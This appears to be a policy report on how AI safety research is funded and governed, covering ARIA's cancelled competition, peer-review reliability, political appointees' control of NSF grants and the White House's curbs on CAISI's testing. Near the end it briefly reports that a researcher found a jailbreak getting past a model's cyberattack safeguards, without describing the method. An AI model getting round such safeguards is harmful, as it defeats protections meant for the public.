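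The largest single grant, £18 million or almost a third of the budget, was to go to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. ARIA (2025) promised to judge applicants on their ability to do the research and their plans for governance and security. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the final applications were due. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how this happened. Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, because AI companies would soon develop many of the same capabilities anyway. One of the two, the chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the cancellation on a call.

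The reasoning was plausible, since AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected when he designed the programme, and an agency that had to finish every competition it started might have wasted £18 million. But nobody outside ARIA had to test his forecast, and the teams had little protection against a change of mind. ARIA then made a larger change, dropping a second round of funding for applications in industry and infrastructure. The first round had included nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Those teams could finish their existing projects.

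Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking proofs, and that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting quarterly batches of proposals for provably secure software, for a programme due to end in late 2027. Within about two years, a programme meant to change how the world deploys powerful AI had become largely a programme for cyber defence. By ARIA's account, no minister ordered this. ARIA's independence from politicians let it change course quickly, but gave researchers no assurance that it would keep to a plan.

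Canada's AI Safety Institute has one stream of projects directed by the government and another led by researchers, as Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* reported. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation separate from the government, steers the second stream with a federal contribution of C$27 million. It made its first ten grants in June 2025, each worth C$100,000 for one year, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. By the end of the year it had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. That is about 9% of the federal contribution.

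Early decisions about subject mattered as much as the choice among proposals. The co-directors said in Lowey's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025) that they would first concentrate on known and emerging risks, rather than the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. A later call, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), was open to projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, and eight projects won grants. CIFAR describes the programme as independent, and the programme keeps the government at a distance from the choice of projects. But the industry department funds it, and one-year grants give researchers little security if the department loses interest.

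### Do better scores lead to better research?

The largest tests come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with what the grants later produced. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, funded projects whose scores were one standard deviation worse tended to earn 15% fewer citations. They also led to 14% fewer later patents and 19% fewer papers with a high impact. The link remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier publications and institutions, so the reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

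Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%. Within this group, the scores did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. When a productive grant and an unproductive one were picked at random, the productive one had the better score 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The little predictive power the scores had came from grants in the top 2%.

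These results are compatible. Reviewers can recognise a few exceptional proposals and a larger number of weak ones, but NIH's cut-off usually falls between the best 10% and the best 20%, where scores are least informative. Both studies cover only funded grants, so they can't show what the rejected projects would have produced. Citations may also follow reputation, in which case reviewers and later readers could be making the same mistake.

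One response is a modified lottery, in which reviewers pick out the good proposals and chance decides among them. *Research Funding*, an article on NIH's system, makes the case for this approach. It would save reviewers from arguing over tiny differences. It would also make political interference easier to see, because under ordinary scoring an official who replaces one good proposal with another can truthfully claim that the two scored almost the same.

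The problem gets worse as money gets scarcer. Widder reports that NSF funds 19% of proposals and that the President's budget request for 2027 would reduce this to 7%. If NSF's reviewers are about as good as NIH's, they couldn't reliably tell most of the additional rejected proposals from the funded ones.

### Disagreement among reviewers

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals. They concluded that the outcome depended more on who reviewed a proposal than on what it contained. They estimated that differences between proposals accounted for none of the variation in scores.

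Discussion doesn't solve this. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents related experiments in which reviewers on the same panel hardly agreed before they met, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that looked at the same proposals was −0.05. Each panel had reached a common view through discussion, and a different panel would have reached another one.

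The zero is easy to misread because NIH had funded all 25 proposals, so none of them was bad. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that reliability falls when only the better proposals are compared. Suppose that, across all proposals, quality and reviewers' errors have equal variance. The reliability of one review is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If quality follows a bell curve and only the best fifth of proposals remain, the variance in quality shrinks to about 0.22 of what it was, while the variance in errors stays the same. Reliability drops to 0.22/(0.22 + 1), or about 0.18, although the reviewers are no worse at their job. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 when they used the full range of proposals at NIH and another American reviewer of biology research.

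The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65, well above zero but below 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who were always harsh or always generous, so removing them or correcting their scores would do little to reduce it. Subject specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

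More reviewers would help. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of a single reviewer's score (r) was 0.26, which implies a reliability of about 0.51 for the average of three reviewers' scores. Reaching 0.75 would take nine reviewers, and few funders could find that many willing experts for each proposal. NSF and ARIA require roughly three.

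Agreement also depends on how highly a proposal scores. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding in 81–82% of cases among the poorer proposals, but in only 33–35% among the top scorers. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among experts in a European Union fellowship scheme, both before and after they met to discuss each proposal. However, high agreement is useful only if the reviewers' judgments are correct.

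### New ideas and home states

In a 2016 paper, Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues reported an experiment at Harvard Medical School on how reviewers treat novelty. They randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 reviewers, who did not know who had written them, and measured novelty by how unusual each proposal's combination of topics was. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Proposals close to the reviewer's own speciality also got lower scores, perhaps because experts notice more flaws in work they know well.

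A low score for a novel proposal may be right, since new ideas fail more often. But Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in 2017 that highly novel papers were also more likely to become major successes in the long run, and that they took longer to collect citations. A funder that judges its reviewers by citations after a few years will therefore overrate safe choices.

Peer review doesn't keep politics out of research funding. A 2009 article by Deepak Hegde found that research institutions received roughly 6% to 10% more NIH funding if their state had a member on the House subcommittee that sets NIH's budget. This can happen even if every reviewer is honest, because legislators can put more money into fields or types of grant in which their local universities are strong before reviewers choose among proposals. This suggests that anyone assessing an AI safety funder's independence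 should look at who wrote the call for proposals as well as who scored them.

Hegde's finding is a reason to watch the budget, but it does little to justify letting politicians make the individual decisions too. None of the evidence on reviewers' errors shows that politicians would make fewer.

### When the reviewers know the applicants

AI safety is a young field, and many of its specialists have worked together, received money from the same donors or taken jobs at the same frontier developers. Truman's worry about favouritism applies fully to it, but a strict rule against reviewing anyone you know would exclude many of the people who best understand the work.

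Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that when applicants to Sweden's Medical Research Council had links to a committee member, the other members gave them better scores, even though the linked member did not score them. A 2008 follow-up by Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten put the bonus at about 15%. So it isn't enough for the conflicted person to step aside, because the remaining members may still do a colleague a favour. ARIA's rule that another director takes over when one has a conflict has this weakness.

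But reviewers with ties also know more. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that their knowledge helped project selection slightly more than their bias hurt it. NIH covers a wide range of research, so it can find other competent reviewers. AI safety funders often can't, which makes both a ban on all ties and reviewers' bias more harmful.

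A small field also loses part of the benefit of having several reviewers. The formula for reliability assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, because they share teachers, employers or favourite theories, the variance of the average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n,

where one reviewer's error has a variance of 1. With ρ = 0.3, it can never fall below 0.3.

| Number of reviewers | Error variance if errors are independent | Error variance if the correlation is 0.3 |
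|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Fifteen reviewers who share an outlook are about as accurate as three who don't. The fifteen would also agree with each other more, so their errors would look like a sound consensus. A reviewer from a neighbouring field, such as computer security or formal verification, may understand a proposal less well but still improve the decision, because she makes different mistakes. A funder would do well to use at least one such reviewer for each proposal, publish the reviewers' ties, and let specialists with ties answer technical questions without giving a score.

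Having several funders helps for the same reason. Suppose any one funder has a 30% chance of accepting a good but unusual proposal. With three funders that judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three rely on the same advisers, the chance stays close to 30%. Joint programmes, such as NSF's with its donors or the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which combines public and private money, can pay for more research. But if they replace separate competitions, researchers with unusual ideas have fewer places to apply after a first rejection.

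## What changes when political appointees have the last word on research grants?

Since August 2025, the United States has been moving control of research grants from career scientists to the president's appointees. The change has gone furthest where the executive could act alone, by cancelling grants, cutting staff and emptying the board that oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF). Congress has protected NSF's budget, but the budget doesn't determine who gets or keeps a grant.

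### What the order requires

President Trump signed the executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* on 7 August 2025. Zhang (2025) describes its main terms in *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants*. A political appointee, or someone the appointee designates, must approve every new grant, every renewal and every withdrawal of grant money. Appointees must also review calls for proposals, partly so that applicants need less legal and technical help to apply. An agency cannot issue new calls until it has a process that meets these requirements.

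Agencies may keep peer review, but only as advice. Under the order, reviewers' recommendations may not be "routinely deferred to, or otherwise treated as de facto binding". NSF's reviewers only ever advised, so this clause formally changes little there. But the final decision moves from career staff, who knew the field and didn't owe their jobs to the president, to a political appointee.

Grants must also fit the president's priorities. They may not support racial preferences in hiring, for example, or initiatives that promote "anti-American values". An official can check a hiring policy against a rule, but "anti-American values" has no agreed test, so whoever applies it has a lot of discretion. Other clauses are easier to defend, such as those under which agencies should spread money beyond "a select group of repeat players" and care more about rigour than prestige. That could help a young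 field like AI safety, where some good researchers work outside famous universities.

Carrie Wolinetz, a former senior adviser at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), supported spreading grant money more widely but doubted that review by political appointees could work. She said NIH has 60,000 grant applications. If one appointee spent ten minutes on each, the review would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Wolinetz expected the review either to cause long delays or to become a formality.

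### Cancelling grants "for convenience"

The order also directs agencies to allow "termination for convenience" in all new grants, and in existing ones where possible, with a few exceptions. This term from government contracting means that the government can end an agreement because it no longer wants it, even if the other side has done everything it promised.

*Grant Slam* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this clause as amounting to a concession that most existing grants did not allow the government to cancel them for such reasons. Wolinetz also thought the order was a reaction to lawsuits over grants that NSF and NIH had already cancelled.

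The courts have given researchers mixed results. By August 2025 they had blocked NSF and other agencies from capping payments for universities' overheads at 15%. But later that month the Supreme Court let NIH cancel grants worth about $783 million while a lawsuit continued. Five justices thought claims over cancelled grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. A researcher who sues there has to rely on the terms of her grant, and a convenience clause would weaken her case. Challenges to a whole competition may do better. Bradley's *Federal Funding Intelligence Brief* (2026) reports that a federal court threw out a $4.04 billion competition run by the housing department.

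### What happened inside NSF

Political review at NSF seems to have started before the order. The agency reportedly began searching its grants for keywords in February 2025. In July more than 100 of its staff signed a letter accusing "unqualified political appointees" of running a "covert and ideologically driven secondary review process". Jesus Soriano, who leads the staff union, said that words such as "woman", "Black" and "climate" got proposals flagged, and that staff could spend hours removing those words.

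Soriano was speaking at an event held by congressional Democrats, but NSF's own emails support part of the story. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages that Democracy Forward, a group that often sues the administration, obtained under freedom of information law. In April 2025 Zachary Terrell, an affiliate of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, sent NSF a list of grants to end. NSF's chief operating officer noticed that it contained "many awards from Congressionally mandated programs". By then NSF had terminated 406 grants and was reviewing 782 more. In May Terrell wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to terminate. He also passed on a list from the Florida governor's office.

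The total number of terminated NSF grants is uncertain. *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026) links to a count of more than 1,700 since Trump returned to office, while NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* puts the number in the thousands.

In December 2025, NSF also reduced its usual minimum for new proposals from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, only one of whom must come from outside in some cases, according to McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*. The University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* gives two reasons: programme officers usually know enough to make a recommendation with fewer reviews, and the change would help NSF award its 2026 money faster. This explanation is plausible, since Widder reports that NSF has lost roughly a third of its workforce since January 2025. The change may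 also help bold ideas. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Zhang that a programme officer with good taste can choose much better than a cautious panel.

The average of fewer reviews is also less reliable. If a single NSF review were as reliable as one at the Austrian Science Fund (0.26), cutting the number of reviewers from three to two would lower the reliability of their average from about 0.51 to 0.41. And an appointee who wants to reject a good proposal would have fewer written reviews to explain away.

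In September 2026 NSF announced broader changes. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, a memo by NSF's acting head (Stone, 2026), promised fewer and simpler calls for proposals and a "portfolio" approach in line with the White House's research priorities. *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the plan includes an office for metascience, the study of how science works. A portfolio can be a sensible way to fund research, but having fewer calls gives whoever writes each one more influence over what scientists study.

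### The budget office's rule

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tried to turn the order into a binding regulation. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), which it proposed in May with NSF and 40 other agencies, would rewrite the rules that govern nearly all federal grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), senior appointees would check applications before any award. Where applicable, discretionary grants would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

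The rule would also let OMB make later changes for all these agencies without each having to adopt them. Its terms on cancelling grants would override conflicting agency regulations unless a statute requires those regulations. NSF could then no longer protect its researchers with its own rules, and the researchers would have to seek protection from Congress instead.

Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* quotes a provision that would let an agency end a grant that doesn't serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". A project could therefore match every priority when it was funded and lose its grant when the priorities changed. If, for illustration, the chance of this were 10% a year, a five-year project would have a 59% chance of reaching the end (0.9⁵). A long project can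 be risky even when the government isn't hostile to it.

Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that the proposal drew almost half a million responses and threats of lawsuits. OMB wanted to finish by 1 October, but a stopgap funding law of 2 September barred it from putting the rule, or anything substantially similar, into effect before 11 December, according to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. The White House then considered an executive order that would let appointees, including OMB's director, block NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that OMB should have no part in deciding individual grants. Within days the White House was reportedly backing away from the order.

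In November, NSF dropped its plan to follow OMB's proposal, at least for now (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). OMB hasn't given up on the proposal. A week earlier, one of its deputy directors had listed the grant rules, including who has final approval, among the administration's current reforms, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). The stopgap law also bans only the rule and close copies of it, not the 2025 order behind it.

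### The dismissal of the National Science Board

On 24 April 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026) quotes an email that told one member the position was "terminated, effective immediately" and gave no reason.

The White House later gave NPR a legal reason, the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *United States v. Arthrex*. The Court held that patent judges whom the Senate had not confirmed could not make final decisions for the government unless a Senate-confirmed superior could review them. The ruling raises a serious question about the National Science Board, because Congress has given the board powers such as approving NSF programmes and awards, and a 2012 law ended Senate confirmation of its members.

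Dismissing the board's members doesn't resolve the constitutional objection to how they were appointed. In *Arthrex*, the patent judges kept their jobs, and the Court let the Senate-confirmed head of the patent office review their decisions. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, told NPR that if the ruling applies to the board, removing its members leaves the problem "unaddressed". New members appointed the same way would have the same defect. The White House also said it would work with Congress to update the statute, which it could have done without dismissing the board. Restoring Senate confirmation would probably fix the constitutional problem and give senators a say over replacements, but it wouldn't by itself stop a president from dismissing members again.

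Widder partly blames the research community for accepting the 2012 change without understanding what it was giving up. In June, two Democrats in Congress, Ro Khanna and Haley Stevens, demanded an explanation for the dismissals, according to IANS's *China gains edge as Trump sacks science board, Democrats warn* (2026). The seats were still empty in September.

Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, responded to the dismissals by saying that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the priorities of both the executive and the legislature. That is fair to expect of advisers, but the board also has decisions to make that Congress assigned to it, and it can't make them without members. Roger Beachy, one of those dismissed, feared that the board would take orders from the administration, though he said it was too early to know.

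The 1950 Act gave the Senate a say over who leads NSF, but the agency has had no confirmed director since Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned in April 2025. Brian Stone, previously its chief of staff, has run it since. Trump nominated Jim O'Neill, a former health official. Reyes (2026) opposed the nomination on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, in *Trump’s Nominee to Run NSF is Unqualified, Conflicted, and a Threat*. The Senate had not confirmed O'Neill by late October 2026, when Stone announced that he would leave at the end of the year. If the post is still vacant then, NSF's leaders will work with the White House to find another acting director.

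### What Congress stopped, and what it didn't

The administration proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget by 57%, which would have left it with under $4 billion. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion, slightly less than before. Adjusted for inflation, that is almost exactly what NSF received in 2006.

| Issue | Outcome by autumn 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's 2026 budget | $8.75 billion, not the 57% cut the president proposed | Congress |
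| OMB's grant rule | On hold until 11 December | Congress |
| Existing grants | At least 1,700 cancelled | Executive |
| NSF's staff | Down by roughly a third since January 2025 | Mostly the executive |
| National Science Board | All 22 members dismissed | Executive |
| Number of reviewers | Minimum of two instead of three | Executive |

Congress was good at stopping things that needed its consent or that it could forbid in a funding law. It did much less about decisions on individual grants and posts, where it would have had to notice each decision and agree on a response. Its control of money is also incomplete. In September 2026 the White House asked Congress to cancel $810 million at other agencies days before the funding expired, so that the money could lapse before Congress decided. According to Akin, the government's audit office has concluded that the law doesn't permit this, but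 the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

The president's 2027 budget request would close NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences and cut its technology directorate by 43%. Only the technology directorate has a statutory charter. Two cases are weak evidence, and the administration may simply value technology more. Still, they fit the argument that writing a public evaluator into law would make it harder to abolish, though that wouldn't ensure it stays well funded.

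### Waste, ideology and the voters' money

The administration's best-documented complaint is about ideology. The Office of Management and Budget cites a 2024 Senate report that examined more than 3,000 NSF grants and said over a tenth of them, worth more than $2 billion, were questionable because they promoted diversity policies or "neo-Marxist perspectives". By the report's count, such projects rose from 0.29% of new grants in 2021 to 27% in 2024.

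The report relied on keyword searches, and Democratic staff in the House published a rebuttal of its methods. A keyword search can't distinguish a study written to advance a political cause from a physics project whose leader promises to recruit more women. The 27% is therefore a poor measure of how much ideological research NSF funded. It may better reflect what applicants thought NSF wanted to hear. The administration has a point if NSF's calls for proposals pushed scientists to profess views unrelated to their work, but a president can correct this by changing the calls, without canceling grants already won under the old ones.

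A White House spokesperson said that the order "restores merit-based grantmaking" and would end wasteful grants. Mass cancellations are hard to reconcile with ending waste. If the government stops a three-year project after two years, it has spent about two-thirds of the money and may never get a usable result. Under OMB's rule, appointees would check whether a grant fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. None of these tests measures scientific merit. The evidence that peer reviewers are too cautious doesn't do much to justify an appointee veto either, because vetoing grants after peer review can't bring back bold proposals that the reviewers have already rejected.

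The remaining argument for political control is democratic. Gennady Samorodnitsky, a Cornell professor whose work NSF has funded, told NPR that the money comes from the government, so the government ultimately decides. This is a good argument for letting elected leaders set priorities, but a weaker one for letting officials pass each other lists of grants in private, because voters can't judge decisions they don't know about. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF. When the emails about cancelled grants came out, the White House said he had been speaking only for his own office. The public learned of the White House's list more than a year after Terrell received it, and the grants on it are still redacted.

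Congress is elected too. When DOGE listed grants from programmes that Congress had required NSF to run, the administration's instructions conflicted with the statute, and the statute should have prevailed.

### Did AI's priority protect AI safety research?

The administration treats AI as a scientific priority and NSF has kept spending on it, but total AI funding can grow while funding for research on how AI fails shrinks. The September memo included a promise to use AI to speed up discovery. NSF also opened a $100 million competition for state and regional AI hubs, but the hubs are for infrastructure. The Department of War named AI Forge, a $40 million initiative, as an area of joint interest with NSF, though it is unclear from the department's announcement whether AI Forge will fund any safety research.

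The last deadline of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme passed a year before Trump returned to office, so the programme's end is weak evidence of political interference. The totals for cancelled grants cover all fields together, so we can't tell from them whether AI safety did better or worse than other fields.

Some kinds of safety research were clearly more exposed than others. The White House wanted to eliminate "misinformation related grants", and OMB lists "AI-powered social media censorship tools" among its examples of waste. Research on how chatbots spread false claims, or on whether a medical model makes more mistakes about women, examines how AI fails, but describing it would also require some of the words that NSF reportedly flagged. Research on whether a model can break into computer networks is less exposed.

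An appointee who cared about AI safety could use the same power to help the field, and could probably fund it faster than a panel would. But researchers who took up that work would be betting that the next appointee agreed. It is safer to study something no administration is likely to object to, and many researchers will do so without telling anyone. Their choices would change the field even if no appointee ever rejected a safety proposal, and counts of cancelled grants wouldn't include them.

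## What has happened to the US government's AI testing centre?

CAISI still tests frontier models, but during 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing reports, and had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about the models it tests. Most of the pressure came from the White House, which could act without a new law because no statute protected CAISI. The main orders and letters are public, but most accounts of the motives come from anonymous officials.

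### A testing office inside a standards agency

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The institute was part of NIST, whose technical standards are mostly voluntary. The leading AI companies also agreed voluntarily to share details of their models.

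In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, took "safety" out of the centre's name and changed its mission. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would now evaluate commercial AI systems and help American innovation while keeping those systems secure. Its daily work seems to have changed less. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden.

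CAISI's staff is well regarded but less than a third the size of its British counterpart's. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). CAISI had about $15 million in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. This small budget limits what CAISI can test, but there is no sign that anyone cut it in 2026 to punish an unwelcome finding.

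### April: the director who lasted four days

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's unnamed sources, who said that he started on Monday 20 April and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. They said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection beforehand.

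Mitchell published a milder version the same day. In this account, Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department picked someone else, and a department official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two versions differ on who made the decision and whether Burns ever held the job. The distinction made little practical difference to him, since no law protected him as either a director or a recruit.

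Officials could reasonably keep a recent Anthropic employee out of this post, because the director oversees tests of models made by Anthropic and its competitors, and friendships and loyalties don't end with a resignation. But they would normally raise such a conflict before someone starts work. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, which would have removed the most obvious financial conflict.

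The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Ball thought it was obvious that Burns lost the job because of his association with Anthropic. That is the most likely explanation, though no official has confirmed it on the record.

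The department replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall was qualified, so the appointment wasn't cronyism. But the White House had shown that it could overrule a choice based on technical skill, and other specialists at AI companies will have noticed what happened to Fall's predecessor, who had moved across the country for the job.

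### May: a missing web page

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would give CAISI new models to test for security flaws before releasing them to the public. By the following Monday, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

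A month later, unnamed people said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while the officials finished an executive order on AI, the Hindustan Times reported. Anyone could verify that the page was gone, but the claim that officials told CAISI to remove it depends on those people's accounts.

If the account is right, the White House was by then deciding what CAISI could tell the public, even about its own agreements. A government might reasonably withdraw an announcement that a new order is about to make outdated. Removing the announcement also did little harm in itself, because journalists had already reported the agreements and nobody has said that the companies cancelled them.

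### The June order

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a revised version in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the main electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to create a classified process within 60 days for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it.

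Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence or approval.

It doesn't mention CAISI. The three agencies must consult NIST when they design the process, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST about a particular model. The May draft let the agencies go directly to NIST's director, but the signed version routes the consultation through the Commerce Secretary. The President had thus used control over the choice of work and access to models to give security agencies the leading role in an area where CAISI already worked. Some administration officials were annoyed because they thought the new group would duplicate CAISI's work.

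The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than CAISI does, and it can compare a model's abilities with classified information about what foreign hackers are trying to do. But it isn't a neutral judge either. Mitchell cites a report that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which would make the agency a customer of a company whose products it has to classify.

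The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, and some in the industry wanted only 14. After Sacks objected, the limit was cut to 30 days, which is the best evidence that industry's allies influenced the order. But it was a limited victory. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, said that Sacks had delayed the order but Trump then signed "practically the same document".

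### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, news broke that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing. In comments quoted by the Hindustan Times, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she did not deny the instruction.

The security argument for a pause was reasonable, because models had become much better at finding flaws in software. A new testing process might also change which results are kept secret, so it made sense to wait until officials settled the rules.

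However, that argument explains only part of the halt, because the order's new process measures just cyber abilities, while CAISI also worked on biological weapons and other dangers. It also does not explain why the halt lasted so long. The 60-day deadline passed on 1 August and the White House finalised the framework for testing that month, but the reports had not resumed by November.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, on 26 June. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) accepts that the NSA's expertise is essential and that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with it, but asks the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and to have it work alongside the NSA. The letter relies on press accounts of the halt, so it doesn't confirm who ordered the halt.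 It does show that the President's opponents weren't the only people concerned.

Budd also described specific uses for the public reports. In September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI published assessments that compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones and described serious security weaknesses. Businesses could use this information to decide whether DeepSeek's models were safe to build on, and researchers could use it in their own tests. Since the halt, officials and developers may still learn what CAISI finds, but a hospital choosing an AI supplier or a university team studying the same danger cannot.

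Outsiders also lost the chance to find mistakes in the tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious error the agent made along the way. Anyone reading a published report can point out such a weakness, but now only the people who still see CAISI's results could spot one in its tests.

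Both reports Budd cites are about Chinese models, so American developers had no obvious reason to want the reports stopped. This counts against the simplest theory, that officials silenced CAISI to please those developers. The halt also prevented CAISI from publishing anything critical about an American model, but there is no public evidence that it was preparing such a report.

### Who decided what happened to Anthropic's models?

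The government's most dramatic action on AI in 2026 came three days after the news of the halt, and CAISI played only a small part in it. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to block cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

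Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then passed on a warning from an Amazon researcher who had found a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, as quoted in the Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

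The June order had ruled out using its own provisions to create a licensing requirement. Lutnick relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so he didn't formally contradict the order. But his legal position was uncertain, because export controls usually cover goods, software or technical information that crosses a border. When foreign customers use a model remotely, it stays on computers in the United States.

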